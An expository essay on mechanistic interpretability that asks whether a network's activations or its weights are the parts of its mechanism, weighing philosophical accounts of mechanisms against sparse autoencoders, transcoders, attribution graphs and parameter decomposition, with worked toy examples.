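# Activations or weights: which are the parts of a neural network's mechanism?

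## Entities, activities and what happens in a forward pass

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts of a system, what those parts do, and how they fit together to produce the phenomenon. Biologists explain nerve signals and heartbeats this way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks, hope to explain the behavior of language models and image classifiers the same way. A trained network contains weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay fixed, and activations, which are the intermediate results it computes afresh for each input. When a network answers a question, it is unclear which of the two are the parts of the mechanism behind the answer.

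Interpretability researchers use activation decomposition methods to look for recurring patterns in the activations, and parameter decomposition methods to break the weights into pieces. Whether these patterns or pieces count as parts of the network's mechanism depends on what a part is, and philosophers of science have given more than one account of that.

### What mechanists count as a part

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to an end state. Entities are things with properties. Activities are what entities do, alone or together, and they produce the changes. Organization covers the entities' location, shape and orientation, and the order, rate and duration of the activities. The account is deliberately dualist. There are no activities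 without entities to perform them, and an entity that engages in no activity does nothing. On this view, strictly speaking, the activity of penicillin cures pneumonia, not the penicillin itself.

Their main example is the sodium channel of a nerve cell, which helps explain depolarization. At rest, the inside of the cell is at roughly −70 millivolts, and depolarization is the swing of that voltage towards the positive. Each channel is a protein in the cell membrane, with a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch that works as a gate. When a wave of depolarization arrives along the cell, it repels these charges. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore, and a hairpin-shaped stretch of the protein moves into the opening, where its own charges make the pore selective for sodium. Sodium ions then flow in, and the voltage peaks at about +50 millivolts. The channel, its gate and the ions are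 entities. Repelling, rotating, opening and flowing are activities. The organization includes the channel's place in the membrane, the difference in sodium concentration between inside and outside, and the order of the steps.

Much of this structure is in place before anything happens. Machamer and colleagues say that most features of the set-up, such as the arrangement of charges on the channel, are parts of the mechanism rather than inputs to it.

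Stuart Glennan had earlier defined a mechanism for a behavior, in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (1996), as a complex system that produces the behavior through "the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". Glennan later replaced the laws with generalizations about change, so that two parts interact when a change in one causes a change in the other. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and the organization of both. Each operation typically has an active part, which starts or maintains it, and at least one passive part, which the operation changes. When a chamber of the heart contracts, the chamber is active and the blood it moves is passive.

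The accounts differ over whether a part has to be stable. In Glennan's *Rethinking mechanistic explanation* (2002), parts are objects whose properties stay fairly constant as long as nothing intervenes on them. Machamer and colleagues require only that an entity have the properties its activities need, and they identify entities by their properties and their location in space and time. Bechtel and Abrahamsen differ most from Glennan, because they allow an operation to turn a part into a different kind of part. An enzyme's substrate, the molecule on which the enzyme works, is a part even though the reaction uses it up.

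In a network, a pattern of activations that lasts for one step of a computation easily counts as one of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's passive parts, but it is an awkward fit for Glennan's objects. Weights are as stable as Glennan could want, but none of their properties change while the network runs, so they do not obviously take part in interactions as he later defined them. Bechtel and Abrahamsen are more lenient here too, since they say that an operation has to change its passive part but only *may* change its active one.

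The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word "mechanism" rather than give necessary and sufficient conditions, so we can't use these definitions as a checklist. To decide what the parts of a network's mechanism are, we have to look at what happens inside the network and ask which description fits best.

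### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or it might represent a piece of text. The network passes the list through a series of layers, and the numbers that come out of each layer are that layer's activations. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

A simple layer first multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a weight matrix, which is a grid of numbers. To compute each output, it multiplies each incoming number by the matching entry in one row of the matrix and adds up the results. The layer then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, to each sum. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying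 by two matrices in turn has the same effect as multiplying by a single combined matrix. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

Layers in real networks are large. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and decomposed a small language model with four layers and about 67 million parameters. The model represents each position in a text by 768 numbers, which a matrix of about 2.4 million weights in each layer expands to 3,072. These weights stay fixed during a forward pass, while the 768 numbers differ from one position to the next.

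A layer's activations at one moment, say a list of 768 numbers, can also be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Researchers often find that a direction in this space corresponds to a recognizable property of the input, such as being in French. Such a direction is called an activation feature, and the feature's activation is how far the current point lies along it. The word "feature" thus covers both the direction, which is lasting, and the degree to which it is present on a given input, which is momentary.

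If each feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. Networks appear to use more features than that, an arrangement researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional layer if they point along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. If only the feature along (−0.5, 0.87) is present, at strength 1, measuring the activations along (1, 0) gives −0.5, although the feature along (1, 0) is absent. A ReLU can set this false reading to zero. But if both features are present at strength 1, the measurement along (1, 0) gives 0.5 instead of 1, which a ReLU doesn't correct. Superposition works tolerably when few features are present at a time.

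### One layer, split into two components

Weights can also be split into components. Most of the recent work uses rank-one matrices, each defined by two lists of numbers called its reading direction and its writing direction. The component multiplies each entry of the input by the matching entry of its reading direction and adds up the results to get a single number. Its output is the writing direction multiplied by that number.

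Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). It turns an input (x, y) into (2x, x + 3y). W is the sum of two rank-one components:

- Component A reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1). As a matrix it has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).
- Component B reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 3). As a matrix it has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3).

Three inputs show how the work divides between them.

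| Input | A's reading | A writes | B's reading | B writes | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (2, 4) |

Only A contributes on (1, 0), only B contributes on (0, 1), and both contribute on (1, 1), where their contributions add. None of these outputs is negative, so a ReLU would leave them unchanged. Component A is the same on every row, and only its reading, and hence what it writes, varies. When the input is at right angles to a component's reading direction, as (0, 1) is to A's, the reading is zero and the component has no effect on anything downstream. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as one reason to think that a network does not use all its weights on every input.

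They measure how strongly a component responds by its component activation, which is the reading multiplied by the length of the writing direction. They scale the reading because the same component can be described in many ways. For example, A could instead read (2, 0) and write (1, 0.5), which would double every reading but leave the matrix unchanged. With the scaling, A's component activation on (1, 0) is about 2.24 under either description, and B's on (0, 1) is 3.

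A component can respond strongly to an input without affecting the final output. On the input (0, −1), component B has a reading of −1 and writes (0, −3), so its component activation is −3, the same magnitude as on (0, 1). The ReLU then turns (0, −3) into (0, 0), which would also be the result if B were deleted or halved. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a separate quantity, causal importance, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much the network needs a component on a given input. For B on (0, −1), the correct value is 0. Superposition makes the two measures differ more, because overlapping directions give many components small readings that don't affect the output.

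Because of the nonlinearity, what one component contributes to the output can also depend on what the others write. On (1, −1), A writes (2, 1) and B writes (0, −3). The sum is (2, −2), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). If A and B are passed through the ReLU separately, the results are (2, 1) and (0, 0). These do not add up to (2, 0), because in the full layer B's −3 cancels the 1 that A writes in the second coordinate.

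A further complication concerns the split itself. W is also the sum of two quite different components:

- Component C reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0).
- Component D reads (1, 3) and writes (0, 1).

On the input (1, 0), C writes (2, 0) and D writes (0, 1), which again sum to (2, 1). Both components are active on this input, whereas the earlier split needed only A. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) state more generally in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition matches the mechanisms the network uses.

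Parameter decomposition methods narrow the choice by favoring splits that need few components on each input. By that standard, A and B are the better split for the three inputs in the table, with four uses of a component against five for C and D. That changes if the layer receives only (3, −1) and (0, 1). On (3, −1), D's reading is 3 − 3 = 0, so only C is needed to produce the output (6, 0), while the other split needs both A and B. On (0, 1), each split needs one component, D or B. C and D are therefore the better split for these two inputs. The weights in W are the same in both cases, so the case for choosing one split over another rests partly on the network's activations.

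*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) allows a matrix to have more rank-one components than it has rows or columns, so that the method can pick out computations on features in superposition. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have three components, each reading one of three overlapping features.

### Candidate assignments of the roles

Philosophers who have applied mechanist ideas to networks leave the choice of parts fairly open. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want researchers to describe a network through the organized activities of its functionally relevant components, where any unit or structure qualifies if it serves a specific function in the system. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, lists neurons, connections, circuits and features among the entities. In his account of an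 image classifier, he counts initializing the parameters as part of the set-up conditions. He also concedes in a footnote that it may be unclear how network structures qualify as mechanistic entities at all, and he assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of something in the hardware.

Interpretability researchers often compare neural networks to ordinary software. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that features are roughly like a program's variables and a layer's activations like its state. The comparison helps show what each kind of number does, but it does not determine which numbers are the mechanism's parts. A programmer explaining how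 a program sorts a list will mention both the variables and the instructions, without needing to decide which are entities.

One assignment makes features the entities and weights the connections between them. In the small layer, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the input are features, and each output coordinate is a feature of the next layer. The weights 2 and 1 determine how strongly the input feature (1, 0) drives the two outputs, and the weight 3 determines how strongly (0, 1) drives the second. The activities are the features' excitation and suppression of one another, and the weights belong to the organization, like the wiring between nerve cells. This assignment is attractive because features are often recognizable properties of the text or image, so people can follow an explanation in terms of them. The entities also differ from one input to the next, as one would expect of whatever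 accounts for the different outputs. The assignment fits less well with Glennan's demand for stability, which a feature meets if it is understood as a direction, since that lasts as long as the weights do, but not if it is understood as an activation, which is gone after the forward pass.

Another assignment makes weight components the entities and treats activations as what they do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first of the current parameter decomposition methods, starts from the claim that a network's parameters implement its mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise object that activation-based methods are hard to relate to "the actual objects that are doing the computations", by which they mean the parameters together with the nonlinearities. Component A is then a thing with lasting properties, its two directions. It is active on (1, 0) and (1,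 1) and idle on (0, 1), as a sodium channel is idle while the cell rests. The output (2, 1) is a trace of A's activity, not a separate entity. This assignment fits imperfectly. A sodium channel changes shape when it opens, whereas A is the same whether or not it contributes. A list of weight components also omits the nonlinearities, which Bushnaq and colleagues count among the objects that compute.

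The remaining candidate counts both activations and weights as entities. Cao and colleagues describe activations as representing information and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing new information into later activations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's vocabulary fits this description well. Component A is the active part, and the incoming pattern (1, 0) is the passive part. The operation turns that pattern into (2, 1), which a component in the next layer can then operate on. The heart's chamber and the blood are related in the same way, and few physiologists would want to leave either off the list of the heart's parts. But this candidate requires more than the other two, because researchers have to identify both sorts of entity. Any W can be split in more than one way, and a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so they have to find a set of features and a set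 of components that fit each other.

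## The view that activation features are the parts and weights connect them

Most research on circuits, the pieces of a network behind particular behaviors, treats features as the parts of the mechanism and weights as the connections between them. Researchers draw a circuit as a graph whose nodes are features. An edge means that the earlier feature, when active, raises or lowers the later one's activation, and the weights determine how strong the edge is.

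### Features as nodes, weights as edges

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) sets out this view in three claims, which it calls speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Its examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier.

One of their circuits detects curves. Some neurons in an early layer respond to simple curves at particular orientations, and neurons in a later layer respond to more clearly defined curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early detector to a late one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the late detector responds most when early detectors are active all along a curve. If the orientations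 are opposed, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting all the circuit's weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

Another neuron in the same network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition and a reason to define features as directions, not simply as neurons.

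Multiplying the weight matrix by two directions gives the strength of the edge between them. In the small layer whose matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), an input feature along (0.6, 0.8) produces the output (1.2, 3), so the feature has an edge of strength 1.2 to the first output and 3 to the second.

### The argument from meaning

Suppose a classifier separates inputs of kind A from inputs of kind B. Its weights determine where the boundary lies, but even with a complete list of them, researchers can't tell whether A and B are cats and dogs or tumors and healthy tissue. The same weights could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. To find out what A and B are, researchers have to look at which inputs activate which features. An explanation without features therefore seems to leave out what the network is doing.

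Even researchers whose main goal is to understand the weights rely on features in this way. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the weights "the fundamental thing you want to understand". But they find a weight between two hidden layers hard to interpret until they know what the neurons it connects represent, so they label each neuron with an image generated to activate it strongly.

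The argument shows that a good explanation has to mention features, but it is less clear that this makes them parts of the network. An explanation of a lock has to mention keys, and a key is not part of the lock. What A and B are also depends on where the inputs come from, which is outside the network on either view of its parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Individual neurons in a language model usually make poor nodes. For example, Anthropic describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If features are directions that many neurons share, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent.

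The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the large network on many inputs and record the activations x at one layer.
2. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix with one row for each candidate feature, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. This gives a list z of feature activations, which is usually much longer than x but consists mostly of zeros.
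3. A decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which researchers choose. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers must also control the length of the decoder's directions, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every feature activation and lengthening every direction.

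The three overlapping directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) show why the penalty helps. When only the feature along (−0.5, 0.87) is present, at strength 1, an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder both use these three directions reconstructs the point exactly, because the ReLU removes the false readings of the other two features. Its feature activations add up to 1. An autoencoder that used the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could also reconstruct the point exactly, but its activations would be 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty is therefore lower for the autoencoder that uses the direction actually present. If two of the three features are present at strength 1, however, each has a reading of only 0.5, and the reconstruction is half the correct size. Like superposition, the method depends on few features being present at a time.

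In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic used an autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which was which scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. The researchers chose the number of features, and a larger set gives a finer description, which makes it harder to say how many parts the layer has.

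### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders provide nodes, but the edges between them are complicated. Most transformer layers contain a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which expands the activations at each position into a larger number of neurons, applies a nonlinearity and shrinks the result. A feature found before the MLP can affect a feature found after it through thousands of neurons. Because each neuron is nonlinear, the strength of the connection between the two features varies with the input. A researcher may find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text without learning whether it does so in general.

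Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the MLP. Their transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. An autoencoder's features describe the activations at one place in the network, whereas a transcoder's features describe the step from the MLP's input to its output. Each transcoder feature has a reading direction in the input space and a writing direction in the output space.

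When an earlier transcoder feature directly influences a later one at the same position in the text, its contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. The activation depends on the input. The connection strength is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads, so it is the same for every input. For example, if the earlier feature writes (0.5, 1) and the later one reads (2, 1), the connection has strength 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. When the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 6 to the later one. When it is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the connection still has strength 2. This is the clearest form of the view that features are the parts, which activate on some inputs, and that weights determine the lasting connections between them.

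The fixed part of the product can be informative without any example texts. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary would activate it. The highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so they concluded that the feature responds to mainly Polish surnames. This weakens the argument from meaning a little, because they needed only a list of tokens in addition to the weights to label the feature.

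Transcoder features were also about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to draw graphs of what a whole language model does on one prompt. In their cross-layer transcoders, a feature reads at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They train all the layers together to minimize the sum of the layers' squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off for large activations, so it comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

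To build an attribution graph for a prompt, researchers replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. They fix the attention patterns, and the denominators used to rescale activations, at their values in the original model. They then add a fixed correction for the transcoder's errors, so that the outputs match the original's exactly. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs, and each edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior.

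Their graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the answer. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. On others, features for the approximate size of the two numbers promote answers near 92. Together, the paths produce 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92.

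Current graphs leave much of a model's computation unexplained, whereas a good enough graph would explain all of it if features and their connections were the whole mechanism. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. The corrections have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain whatever passes through them. Sparse autoencoders also leave a remainder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, so the remainder may only reflect features that nobody has found yet, but the method doesn't guarantee that it consists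 of features.

The edges have a different problem. Millions of features write to and read from the same activations, so the weights connect almost any two of them. Many strong connections join features that are never active together, and these connections have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. To remove it, they scale each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together in real text. Researchers therefore need to know which features are active together before they can tell which connections matter, so the weights alone are not quite the organization of the mechanism.

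Connections weighted in this way can be a better guide to what a feature does than its activations are. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features in a Claude model that respond to the word "green" and promote similar output tokens. Both are active when someone asks the model for the color of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. Their connections explain the difference. The first leads to features for naming colors, and the second leads to features for color codes in programming. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the color-code feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

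A mechanist should find this unsurprising, since an entity counts as a part because of what it does in the mechanism. But the wider test was small and its results were modest. Claude Opus 4.7 received ten groups of similar-looking features and had to guess which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the average rank of the correct feature improved from 0.457 when Opus received only the texts that activated the features to 0.381 when it also received their connections.

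Later work keeps this picture and changes the details. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of why the model attends to one token and not another, which the original graphs did not explain. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in models that generate images. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort features into groups, which researchers had done slowly by hand. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate step. The transcoders in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) can divide a fixed number of active features unevenly across layers. With 360 active features per token, the share of influence that reaches the output without passing through a correction is 0.04 higher than when every layer gets the same number.

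### A thing, a state or a coordinate?

A more basic objection to calling features entities is that a feature's activation is a number that exists at one moment of one forward pass, which makes it look like a state or an event. Similarly, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a given instant matters a great deal to depolarization, but it is a property of the cell, not one of its parts. Like Bushnaq and colleagues, Sharkey and colleagues locate the mechanisms in the parameters and nonlinearities, and they add that activation directions only interact with these mechanisms.

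Defenders can reply that the entity is the lasting direction, and that the activation is what it does on a given input. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every input, and a function continues to exist as its values change. So a feature for French still exists while the network processes English text.

But a direction might still be only a coordinate. We can locate places on Earth by longitude without meridians being parts of the planet. Similarly, a space with 768 dimensions contains infinitely many directions, and researchers can describe the same activations using any set of directions that spans the space. The reply works only if something about the network distinguishes some directions from the rest.

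In an MLP, the nonlinearity does this for the neurons. It acts on each neuron separately, so describing the layer along rotated axes would make a simple operation complicated. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see whether anything comparable supports the features that transcoders find. Many of the features are what they call neuron features, whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these account for over half of all feature activations, although they are a minority of the features.

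The other features looked much less like real parts of the network. They varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. They also did not match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another training run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a close match, or about 2%. Fewer than half of those 22,000 were neuron features, so some other directions also recur, and Shabalin and Piotrowski slightly overstate the result when they write that only neuron features do.

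Neurons also work better as nodes than the example of the neuron for citations and Korean text suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. *ADAG* (2026) also uses neurons as nodes. This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperform neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that finding when they kept only the most active neurons. But after they trained one additional matrix to adjust the output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders capture in the activations therefore appears not to affect what the model does.

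Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in about 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Such a feature is meaningful and could be useful for monitoring a model. But if another training run would not have produced it and the layer's own response shows no trace of it, it is closer to a convention for describing the network than to a part of its mechanism.

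The features researchers find can also depend on the text they train the autoencoder on. Sharkey and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have them. This is weaker evidence against features being real parts of the network, because a feature can exist even if researchers miss it by training on the wrong text.

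So the reply works for some directions, most clearly for neurons, whose reading and writing directions are made of weights. No nonlinearity acts on single coordinates of the shared activations between layers, so the weights that read from and write to those activations are the most obvious thing that could make one direction special. Kamath and colleagues make a related distinction when they treat a transcoder's encoder as weights of the replacement model, but an autoencoder's encoder as "just a tool to infer feature activations".

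### Four arguments against decomposing activations in isolation

Even if some directions are parts, researchers still have to find the right ones. There are four arguments that they can't do so by looking at one layer's activations alone. According to these arguments, a sparse autoencoder finds features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe the activations, but researchers want features of the model, which its computations use.

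Activation features can reflect structure in the data that the network does not use. For example, a network might add two numbers, x and y, where y equals x² throughout the data, so the points lie on a curve. An autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each stretch of this curve. But the network would add the numbers in the same way if the points lay anywhere else, so the curve plays no role in its mechanism. Real data contain far more regularities of this kind than any network can use, and many of them will show up in its activations.

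The usual reply is to test a feature by intervening on it. If the feature is part of the mechanism, changing it should change the output in the expected way, and if it isn't, removing it should do no harm. This test rules out features with no effect. In the example, however, almost any push to the activations changes x + y, including a push along a direction that the autoencoder found only because of the curve. An effect on the output shows that a direction overlaps with something the network uses, so a direction that is merely close to one the network uses would also pass.

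Even if the network does use a curve, it may divide the curve differently than the autoencoder does. Suppose a curve winds through a ten-dimensional space and an autoencoder covers it with 500 features, each for a tiny segment. Later layers might instead use 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely in a few places where small differences affect the result. The two sets would have little in common. The activations at this layer don't show where those places are, since that depends on what later layers do. Autoencoders do find families of features that cover a curve in small segments. For example, those trained on the activations that enter the first layer of GPT-2 small find one for a token's position in the text.

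Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. The model's features are then blue, red, square and circle. Suppose also that their directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An autoencoder that learns these features represents a red square by activating two of them at strength 1, which adds 2 to its penalty. An autoencoder with a single feature for red squares, halfway between red and square, activates only that feature, at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so for any positive λ the loss is lower with the four combinations than with the four features that the network uses.

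Autoencoders don't always learn combined features. If three colors and three shapes are present at once in every possible pairing, nine combined features would have to be active, but only six separate ones. Still, which features the autoencoder learns depends on which description is sparser, and the network itself may not use the sparser one.

Defenders of autoencoders reply to the last two arguments that in both cases the autoencoder has found the right content and divided it differently. People want to know which concepts a model represents, they argue, and "red square" is a good concept. The effect of redness on later layers can be recovered by looking at red squares and red circles together, and it can be useful to study one computation at several levels of detail. But this reply works equally well for raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error and can be combined to give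 every feature of the model. If it didn't matter how the content was divided, autoencoders would be unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on what researchers use the features for. A feature that splits the concept of deception in an odd way may be good enough for checking whether a model represents deception. But a list of parts that includes "red square" and "red circle" is wrong if the network has one part that handles red. To notice the mistake, researchers have to look at the weights, which would show that both features have the same connections to everything that uses color.

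**Approximating x².** A layer of ten ReLU neurons takes in a single number x, and the network combines their activations to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output, and the nine directions at right angles to it have no effect. In a smaller version, three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the network multiplies the results by 1, 2 and 2 and adds them. For x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is also exact for x = 0, 1 and 2, and close to x² between these points.

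The output depends only on how far the activations lie along (1, 2, 2), so moving them along (2, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1) doesn't change it. But as x goes from 0 to 3, the activations follow a bent line through (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1), and nothing about this line shows that (1, 2, 2) is the direction that matters. An autoencoder would probably learn directions that follow the bends. In this toy network, anyone can read the right direction off the next weights. That would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in superposition, with each function spread over ten neurons that it shares with others.

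One reply is that the features an autoencoder finds here would still be active on the inputs where the network needs x², and that x² itself should appear further downstream. That may well be true, and it is unclear how often such leftovers cause problems in real models. Another reply is to use gradients, which measure how the output changes when each activation changes slightly. In the three-neuron network the gradient is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so it identifies the right direction immediately. This works because the gradient contains information about the weights, which the activations lack.

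None of the four arguments shows that features are not parts. All four rest on the premise that the model has features of its own and that the problem is to find them, which someone who regards features as entities can accept. Two muscles are still separate parts of the body even if a surgeon has to trace the nerves to tell them apart. The arguments do undermine the idea that researchers could first list all the entities from the activations and then add the connections.

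### Methods that look beyond one layer

Several methods already use more information than one layer's activations provide.

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the network |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place, plus the network's final output, which should stay the same when the reconstruction takes their place |
| Transcoder | The input and output of one MLP |
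| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers, which it reconstructs together |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The input at one layer, and the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Attribution dictionary learning | Activations together with their estimated effects on later results |

These methods help, but in their basic forms they don't answer all four arguments. A transcoder trained on the x² layer only has to predict the output, so it can ignore the directions that have no effect, but it would still need several features to approximate x². A curve in the activations that the network doesn't use is harder to ignore. If an MLP only rotates a plane, and all the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder can still learn one feature for each stretch of the curve and map it to the rotated stretch. Combined features such as "red square" also still incur a lower sparsity penalty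 than separate ones if the layer passes on both color and shape.

Covering more layers can introduce new errors. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with ordinary transcoders. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the longer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features activate each other in turn, and if the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out that interaction.

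*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps that produces the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties favor this replacement. A graph built from the transcoder would predict the network's behavior correctly but misrepresent the order of the steps, which Machamer and colleagues consider part of a mechanism's organization.

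## The view that weight components are the parts and activations are what they do

Researchers often have to look at a network's weights to tell which features it uses. Supporters of parameter decomposition go further and look for the parts of its mechanism in the weights. On their view, a weight component is an entity, and the activations are the results of what it does when the network processes an input.

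### Why look in the weights

A network's weights start out random, and training changes them in many small steps until the network performs well. The activations don't persist after a forward pass, so whatever the network has learned must be in its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes training as etching a network's mechanisms into its weights, which makes the weights the natural place to look for them.

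This argument is about where the parts came from, but mechanists count something as a part because of what it does. The growth of an embryo explains why a heart has valves, but a valve is a part of the heart because it stops blood from flowing back. Similarly, training shows that the weights hold what the network has learned, but not yet that particular pieces of them do particular jobs when the network runs.

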